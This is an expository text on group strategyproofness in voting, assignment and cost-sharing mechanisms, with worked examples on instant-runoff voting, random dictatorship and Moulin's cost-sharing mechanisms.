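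Ties higher up in a ranking can violate strong group strategyproofness, even under a serial dictatorship in which people choose in a fixed order and later people's choices settle any ties. Suppose person 1 likes houses a and b equally and better than c. Person 2 ranks them a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If person 1 chooses first and reports her tie, person 2 gets a, person 1 gets b and person 3 gets c. If she instead claims to prefer a to b, she gets a, person 2 gets c and person 3 gets b. Person 3 now gets his first choice instead of his second, and person 1 is as well off as before.

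Bogomolnaia, Deb and Ehlers (2005), in *Strategy-proof assignment on the full preference domain*, study assignment rules when people's preferences may include any ties. Ehlers (2012), in *Top Trading with Fixed Tie-Breaking in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, summarises their finding that basically only serial dictatorships are strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient in this setting. The example shows that even these are not strongly group strategyproof.

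With strict rankings, strategyproofness and non-bossiness imply strong group strategyproofness. The implication fails here because person 1 changes her own house from b to a when she helps person 3, so the rule does not count as bossy. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) covers such cases with the condition that nobody can change how well off others are without changing how well off she is herself. In the markets studied there, where some houses are identical, a rule is strongly group strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and meets this condition.

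Top trading cycles needs strict rankings, so in practice designers often break people's ties by a fixed order. This can prevent a swap that would help one owner without hurting the other. Suppose person 1 owns house 1 and is indifferent between the two houses, while person 2 owns house 2 but prefers house 1. If the tie-breaking order favours person 1's own house, they do not trade. Person 1 can get person 2 the swap by claiming to prefer house 2.

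*Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2025) shows that both problems disappear if everyone agrees on which objects are equivalent, so that person 1 and person 2 could not disagree about whether the two houses are equally good. Top trading cycles is then efficient and strongly group strategyproof for every tie-breaking order. Students who apply for rooms at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, rank combinations of building and floor plan, as if all rooms of the same type were interchangeable. If the set of allowed preferences is enlarged in any way that still lets people reverse each strict preference, some tie-breaking order allows a group to manipulate.

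The assumption can easily fail. At West Portal Elementary School in San Francisco, about a quarter of the roughly 120 places are in classes taught in Cantonese. Sandholtz and Tai point out that a family whose children already speak Cantonese may be indifferent between these places and the others, while another family may strongly prefer them.

Even where the assumption holds, Takamiya's uniqueness result for top trading cycles does not carry over. Klaus constructs a different rule, for five people and two types of house, that is efficient and strongly group strategyproof and leaves nobody worse off than with their own house.

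### Which condition to require

The argument for the weak condition is that strong group strategyproofness rules out majority voting on two options, the median on a scale with abstainers, and every efficient rule for assigning objects when people's preferences may include any ties. The extra manipulations it prevents depend on the help of people who gain nothing. Voter 3, for example, would have to learn that her vote is decisive and then lie for a result she doesn't care about.

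But indifferent people are easy to recruit, and there may be many of them. Suppose that in an assembly of 1,001 people, 310 prefer x, 300 prefer y and 391 are indifferent and abstain. Supporters of y need only 11 of the 391 to vote with them to win. Supporters of x can recruit abstainers too, but then the result depends on which side is better organised. Ehlers makes a similar argument for non-bossiness in house allocation, where others may bribe a person who can change the allocation without changing her own house.

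If the same people vote on several issues, the favour can be a vote instead of money, as it was when A and B traded votes on their two motions. Someone who is indifferent on an issue loses nothing by voting as a partner asks. Such a trade can violate even the weak condition, although majority voting on each issue alone satisfies it. Checking the weak condition one decision at a time can therefore badly understate the threat of group manipulation when people care about only a few of many decisions.

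The strong condition also does not fully deal with voters who are easy to recruit, because it leaves out payments. If voter 3 slightly preferred x, a favour worth slightly more to her than her loss would be enough to recruit her, but this would not be a manipulation under either condition. The same borderline case of indifference arises in cost sharing when a person's price equals the value of the service to her.

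Few groups would give every member a veto over an ordinary choice between two policies just to stop abstainers from voting as a favour to others. A veto may be acceptable when one option is an existing right that the group wants to protect, because a single objection should then be enough to block a change.

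## Ranked voting, lotteries and the coalition size needed

When people may rank the options in any strict order, every strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes is a dictatorship, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Coalitions can't manipulate a dictatorship either, so on this domain requiring group strategyproofness excludes no more rules than requiring individual strategyproofness.

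Every other rule with three possible winners fails at some profile, but it may fail at only a few. One voter also seldom decides a large election. To compare such rules, researchers ask how many voters must act together to change the result, and how often some coalition would have reason to.

### The square-root threshold

Suppose 10,000 people have voted for A or B, each choosing independently and with equal probability. Then $k$ more voters arrive who have agreed to back the same candidate. They decide the election if the current lead is smaller than $k$.

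To find out how large the lead tends to be, count each vote for A as $+1$ and each vote for B as $-1$. The lead $D$ is the sum of these numbers. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, so with $n$ independent voters the sum has variance $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here. For large $n$ the sum is approximately normal, so

$$P(|D| < k) \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\right) - 1,$$

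where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Ten allied voters can decide about 8% of such elections, 100 can decide 68%, and 300 can decide 99.7%. In an electorate of a million, the same percentages require 100, 1,000 and 3,000 voters. The coalition needed grows as the square root of the electorate, so it is a shrinking share of it.

Nobody has a reason to lie when there are only two candidates, so these figures measure only the power to change the result. The same arithmetic applies to the gap between the two leaders when there are three or more candidates, and voters whose favourite is trailing may then use that power by misreporting their preferences.

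Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved the general result in 2007 for most scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking. The probability that a coalition can change the outcome tends to 0 if the coalition grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ and to 1 if it grows faster. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved a similar result in 2008 for a much larger class of rules. According to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), this class includes the single transferable vote, Copeland's rule and maximin.

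These theorems do not cover the case where the coalition has $c\sqrt{n}$ members for some constant $c$. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) show in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that the probability then rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $c$ grows, as it does in the race between A and B.

Their argument for large coalitions works for any rule that treats voters alike. If B has at least some fixed chance of winning, then from almost every profile, changing a few times $\sqrt{n}$ ballots is enough to make B win. A coalition several times larger than that almost surely contains enough voters with each ranking to make these changes. However, the constant multiplying $\sqrt{n}$ in the proof is very loose. For three candidates, uniformly random rankings and a 90% chance of success, it is about 386, so the guarantee covers a coalition smaller than the electorate only when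 there are more than about 149,000 voters.

The threshold depends on voters deciding independently and every candidate keeping a real chance of winning. The table shows how often the coalition can decide the race between A and B when one of these assumptions fails.

| How people vote | 10,000 voters, coalition of 100 | 1,000,000 voters, coalition of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each backs A with probability 50% | 68% | 68% |
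| Each backs A with probability 51% | 16% | almost never |
| Each backs A with the same probability, drawn once for everyone between 45% and 55% | 10% | 1% |

In the second row, A's expected lead is 2% of the electorate, while chance variation grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. In a large electorate, B's supporters therefore need about 2% of all voters, or 20,000 in a million. In the third row, a common influence such as a scandal or a recession affects everybody at once, so the lead and the coalition needed to overturn it are both typically fixed shares of the electorate. Real voters follow the same news, so the square-root estimate is usually too low.

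Mossel and colleagues' main theorems require every ranking to have a positive probability, which rules out single-peaked preferences. But they find that the results also hold when voters are spread evenly along a line and the candidates are evenly spaced.

The smooth transition also casts doubt on an old hope in computer science, that people might fail to manipulate an election because working out the right lie is too hard. The hardest cases of many computational problems occur where a probability jumps. Mossel and colleagues point out that there is no such jump here, which suggests that typical cases of manipulation are easy to compute.

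### How often some coalition could gain

The square-root result applies to almost all common rules, so it does not help a designer choose among them. François Durand of Nokia Bell Labs France compares rules by a different measure. He calls a profile coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters, of any size, could change their ballots and elect a candidate whom they all prefer to the winner under honest voting. This is a test of weak group strategyproofness at one profile.

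Suppose 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them B, A, C, and 25 rank them C, B, A. Under plurality, A wins with 40 votes. The 25 who rank C first prefer B to A, and they can make B win by voting for B.

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices, until one candidate remains. Here it eliminates C, and B beats A by 60 to 40. B beats A in any final between the two, so A's 40 supporters can gain only if B is eliminated earlier. They cannot reduce B's 35 first places, and the other 65 ballots are too few to give both A and C more than 35. C's supporters face the same obstacle, so no coalition can gain.

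Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, calls a candidate like B a Super Condorcet Winner. Take any set $K$ of two or more candidates that includes B, and count the voters who like B best within $K$. For a Super Condorcet Winner, this number always exceeds the average,

$$\frac{n}{|K|}.$$

An ordinary Condorcet winner, who beats every rival one to one, needs to meet this condition only for sets of two.

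A Super Condorcet Winner always wins under instant-runoff voting, and no coalition can prevent it. Suppose B is the Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition wants to elect D instead. The coalition must get B eliminated in some round while D is still present. All its members prefer D to B, so none of them ranks B first among the remaining candidates. The voters who do rank B first are all outside the coalition and vote honestly, so B's count is still above the average. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, whose count cannot be above the average, so B survives.

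Small changes in the numbers can remove this protection. If 42 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 31 rank them B, A, C, and 27 rank them C, B, A, then B still wins the final by 58 to 42, but B has fewer than a third of the first places. If five of A's supporters put C first, the counts are 37 for A, 31 for B and 32 for C. The rule eliminates B, whose supporters prefer A to C, and A wins by 68 to 32.

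Durand tested the idea on two collections of preference profiles. One contains 11,215 profiles made by slightly altering 2,243 real ones from Netflix ratings. The other contains 10,044 profiles based on ballots from 162 elections, collected by the organisation FairVote. Under instant-runoff voting, no coalition could gain in 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles. A Super Condorcet Winner existed in 94.05% and 96.20% of them, respectively, so this condition accounts for nearly all of the resistance to coalitions.

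Many of the 10,044 FairVote profiles are close copies of one another, and incomplete ballots are filled in at random. Some voters may also have already voted tactically. Netflix users had no election to influence, but their film ratings may differ in structure from political opinions.

Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) later extended the comparison to all the standard ranked rules. In the Netflix data, which range from three to eleven candidates, a coalition could manipulate less than 12% of profiles under instant-runoff voting for every number of candidates. Under the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, the share was close to the maximum in both the Netflix and FairVote data. FairVote profiles were much harder to manipulate on average than Netflix profiles, but the order of the rules was nearly the same.

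Durand explains this order with a model of voters. Each voter holds one common ranking with probability $\theta$, and otherwise a ranking drawn at random from all possible ones. Each rule has a critical value of $\theta$. In a large electorate, there is almost surely a coalition that can gain if $\theta$ is below this value, and almost surely no such coalition if $\theta$ is above it.

For plurality with $m$ candidates the critical value is easy to find. The leader receives a share $\theta + (1-\theta)/m$ of the votes. A share $(1-\theta)/2$ of the voters prefer any given rival, and they win if they all vote for that rival and outnumber the leader's supporters:

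$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} > \theta + \frac{1-\theta}{m} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \theta < \frac{m-2}{3m-2}.$$

With five candidates, the critical value is 3/13, or about 23%. The table gives rounded values for seven rules. A low value means the rule resists coalitions even when voters have little in common.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
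| Instant-runoff | eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, round by round | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with runoff | holds a final between the two candidates with the most first places | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Maximin | elects the candidate whose worst one-to-one result is best | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny | finds the ranking that conflicts least with voters' pairwise preferences and elects its top candidate | 14% | 20% | 23% |
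| Plurality | elects the candidate with the most first places | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | gives more points for each higher place | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Veto | elects the candidate with the fewest last places | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under Borda's rule, a rival's supporters can lower the leader's score by ranking her last. Doing this under instant-runoff voting does not reduce her votes, because their ballots do not count for her while the rival is still in the race.

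For five candidates, the model's predicted order of voting rules closely matches the order in both collections. The main exceptions are Bucklin's rule, which compares median ranks, and Coombs' rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. The model's only input is the number of candidates, and Durand did not fit it to the data.

Instant-runoff voting is easier to manipulate when no candidate stands out. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) studies large electorates in which every ranking is equally likely. The probability that some coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting is 16.9% with three candidates, 49.9% with five and 96.2% with fourteen. The probability reaches 100% for plurality, Borda and maximin with three or more candidates, and for plurality with runoff with four or more.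 In such an electorate of $n$ voters, the candidates' totals typically differ from their averages by only about $\sqrt{n}$ votes, while nearly half of the voters prefer any given rival to the winner.

These percentages include manipulation by coalitions that may contain thousands of strangers. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore recommend reading them as a measure of how often voters would regret having voted honestly, rather than as a forecast of actual manipulation. They cite a 2023 result by Xia that, for coalitions of at most $B$ members, the probability of manipulation falls roughly as $B/\sqrt{n}$. A small group's chances thus shrink as the electorate grows, even under rules that a coalition of unlimited size can almost always manipulate.

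Resistance to coalitions is only one criterion for judging a voting rule. Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate may lose because some voters moved her up in their rankings, and the rule does not always elect a Condorcet winner. A rule can avoid the second fault by electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and using instant-runoff voting otherwise. Durand shows that this combination also has a critical value of 0.

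### Lotteries over the options

A group can also choose by lottery. Random dictatorship draws one person at random and selects that person's favourite. Nobody can gain by lying on their own, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then naming their true favourite is best for them.

A voting rule that uses lotteries is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities fit their true ranking. Gibbard showed in 1977 that few rules meet this standard. His work implies that random dictatorship with equal chances for every voter is the only one that also treats voters alike and chooses an option whenever everyone ranks it first, as Lederer (2025) recounts in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

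Two voters can manipulate random dictatorship by acting together. Suppose two people choose among a, b and c. Person 1 values a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0, while person 2 values b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0. If both are honest, a and b each win half the time, and each person expects 0.5. If both name c, it wins for certain and each gets 0.9. Both are strictly better off, so random dictatorship violates even weak group strategyproofness. However, each would do even better by breaking the agreement. If person 1 names a while person 2 names c, person 1 expects 0.95.

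Once the group has drawn a name, the rule is an ordinary dictatorship, which no coalition can manipulate. The pair gains only by agreeing before the draw, when each can give up a chance of winning in return for the other doing the same. A lottery over group strategyproof rules may therefore not be group strategyproof, even though lotteries always preserve individual strategyproofness.

The gain also depends on the size of the coalition. Among $n$ voters, the pair controls a share $2/n$ of the probability, and each member gains $0.8/n$, or 0.00008 with 10,000 voters. If the whole electorate consists of two equal camps with these preferences, and everybody names c, each person gains the full 0.4. A coalition of 100 among 10,000 voters always controls 1% of the probability, so there is no square-root threshold. In the even race between A and B, the same 100 voters could decide the result 68%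 of the time.

Larger coalitions can also gain from weaker compromises. If ten people have ten different favourites and value each other's favourites at 0, each expects 0.1 from reporting honestly. If they all name a shared second choice that each values at 0.2, each gets 0.2 instead.

Unequal chances do not solve the problem. Suppose person 1 wins the draw with probability $p$ and person 2 with probability $q$, both positive. Each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a common second choice at $u$. If both name the second choice, person 1's expected utility changes from $p$ to $(p+q)u$, and person 2's from $q$ to $(p+q)u$. Both gain if $u$ is close enough to 1. By Gibbard's theorem, strategyproof lotteries that respect unanimity over three or more options are all random dictatorships, possibly with unequal chances. Therefore, only those that give one person all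 the probability also resist pairs. Barberà's *A Note on Group Strategy-Proof Decision Schemes* (1979) covers this subject.

Without unanimity, other strategyproof lotteries exist. For example, a group could toss a coin to decide whether to hold a majority vote between a and b or between c and d. No individual can gain by lying, but two voters can gain by trading votes, as they can under issue-by-issue majority. Suppose one voter strongly prefers a to b and slightly prefers d to c, a second strongly prefers c to d and slightly prefers b to a, and a third prefers b to a and d to c. If everyone votes honestly, the winner is b or d, depending on the coin. If the first two voters both back a and c, the winner is a or c, and before the toss both expect to be better off.

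Random dictatorship also leaves much to chance. In an assembly of 101 people, an option that one person loves and the other 100 rank last has about a 1% chance of winning. Lederer looks for more decisive rules by requiring strategyproofness only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. One of his rules picks an option for certain if all but at most $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship.

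A voter can gain by misreporting only when her second choice is one vote short of certain victory. If she names it, she gives up a $1/n$ chance of her favourite but may avoid a $k/n$ chance of her worst option. On a scale where her favourite is worth 1 and her worst option 0, she never gains from this if her second choice is worth at most $1/(k+1)$. This limit is one half for $k = 1$ and about 0.09 for $k = 10$, so the more decisive versions of the rule suit only people who care about little except their favourite.

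Lederer proves that a rule cannot give any option much more probability than its share of first-place votes if it is strategyproof for voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two options and never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

Strategyproofness for a chosen set of utilities still prevents some group manipulation. Lederer shows that voters with the same true preferences can never gain by misreporting together, because if they switch to their misreports one at a time, no switch helps any of them.

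The protection does not extend to groups whose members have different favourites. Take Lederer's rule with five voters and $k = 1$, so that an option needs four first places to win for certain. Two voters name x, a third names z, person 1 likes a best, and person 2 likes b best. Persons 1 and 2 each value their favourite at 1, x at 0.4 and the other options at about 0. The value of x is within the limit of one half, so neither can gain by lying alone. If both are honest, x wins with probability 2/5 and each expects about 0.36. If both name x, it wins for certain and each gets 0.4.

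## Moulin's cost-sharing mechanisms

Under issue-by-issue majority and random dictatorship, members of a coalition gain by trading concessions. Such trades are harder to arrange when a mechanism can charge people and exclude them. Suppose some neighbours want to join a water network and must cover its cost themselves, and each cares only about whether she gets a connection and what she pays for it. For this narrow domain, Hervé Moulin found a large family of mechanisms that are strongly group strategyproof and have no dictator. They work only if the provider can exclude people, which a network operator can do but a group that sets the behaviour of one shared AI model cannot.

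Let $v_i$ be the most that person $i$ would pay for the service. If she gets it at price $x_i$, her gain is $v_i - x_i$. If she doesn't get it, she pays nothing and her gain is 0. The mechanism asks everyone to report their value and then chooses a set $S$ of people to serve, at a total cost of $C(S)$. A cost-sharing method specifies in advance, for every possible set $S$, the **cost share** $\xi_i(S)$ that each member would pay. The method is **budget balanced** if the shares always add up to the cost, and **cross-monotonic** if nobody's share rises when more people join:

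$$\sum_{i \in S} \xi_i(S) = C(S), \qquad\quad \xi_i(T) \le \xi_i(S) \ \text{ whenever } i \in S \subseteq T.$$

For example, an equal split of a fixed cost meets both conditions.

### The algorithm

A Moulin mechanism uses the reported values to simulate a series of offers.

1. Start with everybody.
2. Offer each person in the current set her share for that set.
3. Remove everyone whose reported value is below her share.
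4. If anyone left, return to step 2 with the smaller set. Otherwise, serve the current set at the current shares.

Suppose that serving any group costs 12, split equally, and that three people value the service at 7, 5 and 3.

| Round | Values of those still in | Share offered | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 4 | the person with value 3 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | 6 | the person with value 5 |
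| 3 | 7 | 12 | the person with value 7 |

Nobody gets the service, although it is worth 15 to the three of them together and costs only 12.

With values of 9, 7 and 3, the third person still refuses in the first round, but the other two accept a share of 6 each. The cost is 12 with or without her, so excluding her loses the group the full 3 that the service was worth to her.

### Why no coalition can gain

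Let $S$ be the set that the mechanism serves when everyone is honest. Suppose a coalition misreports, the mechanism serves $S'$ instead, and no member of the coalition is worse off.

Everyone in $S'$ then has a true value of at least her share $\xi_i(S')$. People outside the coalition reported honestly and accepted their shares. A coalition member who paid more than her value would have a negative gain, so she would be worse off than under honest reporting, which never gives anyone a negative gain.

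Under honest reports, the mechanism starts with everybody, which includes all of $S'$. As long as the current set contains $S'$, cross-monotonicity guarantees that each person in $S'$ faces a share of at most $\xi_i(S')$, which she can afford. The mechanism therefore never removes any of them, so $S$ contains $S'$. By cross-monotonicity again, everyone in $S'$ pays at least as much as she would have paid in $S$. Coalition members outside $S'$ get nothing and pay nothing. So no member of the coalition has gained, and the mechanism is strongly group strategyproof.

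The same argument shows that the mechanism always finds the largest set in which everyone can afford her share.

In the example with values of 7, 5 and 3, the third person could report 4 instead of 3. All three would then accept a share of 4. The first person would gain 3 and the second 1, but the third would lose 1. She would lie only if the others compensated her, which they could do out of their combined gain of 4. If only the second person lied, reporting 6, he and the first person would pay 6 each, and he would lose 1.

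Without cross-monotonicity, even an individual can sometimes manipulate the algorithm. Suppose it costs 4 to serve one person and 12 to serve two, again split equally, and two people each value the service at 5. Both refuse the first offer of 6, so nobody is served. If one of them lies and reports 6, only the other drops out, and the liar's share falls to 4, a gain of 1 for her.

### Which costs can be shared this way

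Cross-monotonic, budget-balanced shares always exist when the cost function is **submodular**. This means that a new person adds no more to the cost of a large group than to the cost of a smaller group within it:

$$C(T \cup \{i\}) - C(T) \ \le \ C(S \cup \{i\}) - C(S) \quad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ i \notin T.$$

A fixed, tree-shaped network of pipes has submodular costs if the pipes never fill up, because adding neighbours to the network never increases the extra pipe needed to reach another.

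One way to share these costs is to rank people in a fixed order. The first person on the list pays what it would cost to serve her alone, and each later person pays only the extra cost that she adds. The **Shapley value**, named after Lloyd Shapley, averages these charges over all possible orders:

$$\xi_i(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|S|-|T|-1)!}{|S|!}\,\big[C(T \cup \{i\}) - C(T)\big].$$

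On a tree of pipes, the Shapley value divides the cost of each pipe equally among the people who use it. If three neighbours share a main that costs 12 and one of them also needs a branch that costs 3, they pay 4, 4 and 7.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, state a converse that Moulin had proved. If costs are submodular, every budget-balanced, group strategyproof mechanism gives people the same gains as a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares, provided it never pays people to take part, never charges anyone more than she reported, and lets anyone secure the service with a high enough report.

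The designer has fewer options when people can ask for several units of the service. According to Moulin's *Incremental cost sharing* (1999), if costs are submodular and marginal costs fall, coalition strategyproofness almost forces the designer to use a fixed order. If marginal costs rise, the mechanism must hand out units one at a time at marginal cost, in a sequence fixed in advance, so two people with identical costs and values may pay different prices because of their places in the sequence.

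Cross-monotonic shares that balance the budget also ensure that no group within $S$ can save money by leaving to set up its own service. The group pays no more as part of $S$ than it would if the mechanism served it alone, and in that case its payments would equal the cost of serving it.

### Covering the cost or serving everyone who should be served

Serving all three people in the example costs 12, and together they are willing to pay 15, so a mechanism that maximised total gain would serve them all. Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, show that when costs are submodular, no strategyproof mechanism can always both maximise total gain and cover the cost exactly. They compare Moulin mechanisms with the marginal cost pricing mechanism, the only reasonable mechanism that always serves the efficient set.

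Let $w(N)$ be the largest possible total value minus cost, and $w(N \setminus \{i\})$ the largest possible without person $i$. The marginal cost mechanism serves the efficient set and charges each person in it

$$x_i = v_i - \big[w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})\big],$$

so each person's gain equals what her presence adds to the total. Nobody can gain by lying alone. When a single cost of 12 serves any group, the formula charges each person 12 minus the others' values, or nothing if those values already reach 12. People with values of 7, 5 and 3 pay 4, 2 and 0. The revenue is 6, and somebody outside the group must pay the other 6.

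A coalition can increase this deficit. If the first two people both report 12, no participant pays, those two are strictly better off, and the outside funder covers the full 12. The mechanism therefore fails even weak group strategyproofness.

One person can sometimes help another without coordination. If only the first person raises her report, from 7 to 9, she still pays 4, but the second person's price falls from 2 to 0. Moulin and Shenker show that, under this mechanism, someone who already gets the service can always overstate her value without hurting herself or anyone else.

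Cheaper technology can also increase the deficit. Suppose it costs 6 to serve one person, 10 to serve two and 12 to serve three, and all three people value the service highly. Each pays the marginal cost of 2, which leaves a deficit of 6. If the cost of serving three falls to 10, the marginal cost is zero, so nobody pays and the deficit is 10.

Moulin and Shenker conclude that budget-balanced mechanisms are preferable for this kind of problem because they resist manipulation by coalitions and let the designer choose among many ways of sharing the cost.

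### How much welfare is lost

In the example, the three people lose 3 because the mechanism serves nobody. The loss is largest when each person refuses by a tiny margin. If the values are just below 12, 6 and 4, the service is worth almost 22 and costs 12, so the loss is almost 10.

The worst loss under any cross-monotonic method can be found by adding people to the group one at a time, in some order, and recording each person's share when she joins. If each person's value is just below her recorded share, everyone eventually drops out, and the loss is almost the sum of the recorded shares minus the total cost. Moulin and Shenker prove that the worst loss equals this difference for the order that makes it largest.

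When 12 is split equally, the recorded shares are 12, 6 and 4 in every order and add up to 22. If shares follow a fixed ranking instead, the highest-ranked person in the current group pays 12 and the others pay nothing. When people join from highest rank to lowest, the recorded shares add up to 12. When they join in the reverse order, each pays 12 on arrival, and the shares add up to 36. The worst loss is then $36 - 12 = 24$, compared with 10 for the equal split.

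The average over all orders is 22 for both methods, as for any budget-balanced method, because the average share in a group is always the group's cost divided by its size. The sum in a method's worst order is at least this average, and the two are equal only if every order gives the same sum. Only the Shapley value has this property, so its mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss of any budget-balanced Moulin mechanism. This holds for all submodular costs.

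When one fixed cost serves any group of $n$ people, this worst-case loss is the cost multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n},$$

which grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$. For ten people it is 1.93 times the cost. The worst deficit of the marginal cost mechanism never exceeds the cost itself.

*Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) extends this analysis beyond submodular costs. A method is $\alpha$-summable if, for every group and every order, the recorded shares add up to at most $\alpha$ times the group's cost. If the shares also always cover the cost, the Moulin mechanism loses at most $\alpha - 1$ times the cost of serving the efficient set.

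The reason is easiest to see when the mechanism serves nobody. Suppose the members of the efficient set leave it in the order in which the mechanism removed them. Each member valued the service at less than the share she refused. By cross-monotonicity, that share was no higher than her share would have been among only the members of the efficient set who had not yet left. The values in the efficient set therefore add up to less than $\alpha$ times its cost.

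For submodular costs, the Shapley value is $H_k$-summable, where $k$ is the size of the efficient set and $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. With 100 people, the welfare loss is at most 4.2 times the cost. No bound exists on the fraction of welfare lost, which would be a more natural measure. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof that any strategyproof mechanism whose revenue covers the cost without exceeding a fixed multiple of it sometimes serves nobody when a positive gain is possible. Their bound relative to cost still guarantees a fraction of the possible gain when the service is worth much more than it costs. For 100 people, if the possible gain is at least 8.4 times the cost, the Shapley mechanism achieves at least half of it.

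Some other cost functions lead to larger losses. In the Steiner tree problem, the provider builds the cheapest network that connects the served users to a source, and the resulting costs are generally not submodular. Here the best possible bound for a Moulin mechanism that covers its costs grows as the square of the logarithm of $k$.

A designer can reduce the loss by charging less. If the Shapley shares are divided by $\sqrt{H_n}$, fewer people refuse, but the mechanism may recover only $1/\sqrt{H_n}$ of the cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan measure the result by adding the cost of the service to the values of the people left out, and comparing this total with the smallest possible one. For 1,000 people, the guaranteed upper bound on this total falls from 7.5 to 4.5 times the minimum, while revenue may fall to 37% of the cost.

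Dropping resistance to coalitions would not remove the logarithmic loss. Roughgarden and Sundararajan report a later proof that it also applies to mechanisms that only prevent lies by individuals, even if they are randomized and cover the cost only approximately. Since the Shapley mechanism comes close to this limit, most of the lost welfare comes from requiring strategyproofness and cost recovery together, and resistance to coalitions adds little to the loss when costs are submodular.

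### How much of the cost the shares can recover

If costs are not submodular, there may be no cross-monotonic shares that add up to the full cost. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a technique for finding how much of the cost cross-monotonic shares can recover. The following example uses the same kind of argument.

Suppose ten villages have ten people each, and a coach trip costs 1 and can carry at most one person from each village. The cost of serving a group is then the largest number of its members who come from the same village. Choose a village at random, and serve all ten of its people together with one randomly chosen person from each of the other nine villages. Serving these 19 people takes ten trips and costs 10.

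The nine outsiders could share one trip, so they would pay at most 1 in total if the mechanism served only them. By cross-monotonicity, they pay no more than that in the larger group. Any one of the ten villagers could also share a trip with the nine outsiders. Those ten people would pay at most 1 in total, and each of them is equally likely to be the villager, so the villager's expected share is at most 1/10. By cross-monotonicity, the ten villagers together pay at most 1 on average in the larger group. Some group of 19 people therefore pays at most 2 towards a cost of 10. With 100 villages of 100 people, some group would pay at most 2 towards a cost of 100.

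This is a set cover problem, in which a provider must choose the cheapest collection of sets that together include everyone served. The table lists the limits for several kinds of service.

| Service | What the provider pays for | Share of the cost that cross-monotonic shares can always recover |
|---|---|---|
| Any service with submodular costs | for example, pipes on a fixed tree | all of it |
| Steiner tree | the cheapest network that connects users to a source | at most a half |
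| Facility location | opening sites and connecting each user to one of them | at most a third |
| Vertex cover | posts at junctions, so that each served street has one at an end | a fraction that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{n}$ with $n$ junctions |
| Set cover | sets that together include everyone served | a fraction that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ with $n$ people |

The limits of a half and a third are exact, because known cross-monotonic methods reach them. A provider who must cover the full cost of facility location could triple the shares, but some groups would then pay up to three times what it costs to serve them.

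### Acyclic mechanisms

A designer can recover more of the cost by requiring only weak group strategyproofness. Aranyak Mehta, Tim Roughgarden and Mukund Sundararajan proposed acyclic mechanisms, which make offers in a set order and restart with the remaining people whenever someone refuses. A person's share may fall when someone else leaves, as long as the mechanism has not yet offered that share to them. Roughgarden and Sundararajan report that, for several classes of problems, acyclic mechanisms recover more of the cost or lose less welfare than any Moulin mechanism.

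The simplest version offers each person a price in turn, and the price depends on who has already accepted. Suppose a coalition misreports, and consider the first member whose answer differs from her honest one. Everyone before her answered as they would have if the coalition had been honest, so her price is unchanged. If she accepts a price she would have refused, she pays at least her value. If she refuses a price she would have accepted, her gain is 0, and answering honestly would have given her at least that. Either way she is not strictly better off, so the mechanism is weakly group strategyproof.

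The mechanism may still fail the strong condition. Suppose A is first in line, and her price is 6. If she accepts, B's price rises from 5 to 7 because A and B share a pump with limited capacity, while C's price falls from 8 to 4 because A and C share a pipe. B and C would both buy at either price. If A's value is exactly 6, she is indifferent between refusing, which helps B, and accepting, which helps C. However the mechanism breaks the tie, either B or C can gain by recruiting her.

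*Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains (2019)* extends these ideas to people who may want several goods. It relaxes cross-monotonicity for mechanisms that make repeated offers, and gives conditions under which these mechanisms are weakly group strategyproof, recover a constant fraction of the cost and have a logarithmic efficiency bound.

### Indifferent bidders

The treatment of ties also matters in Moulin's algorithm. Suppose the three people who share a cost of 12 value the service at 7, 5 and 4. The third person is indifferent to getting the service at a price of 4. The algorithm keeps her, so all three get the service. If it removed indifferent people instead, the other two would refuse the higher prices, and nobody would get the service. By reporting 5, she could restore the service at a price of 4 each, which would benefit the other two and leave her no worse off. With an equal split,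 the mechanism must therefore serve indifferent people to be strongly group strategyproof.

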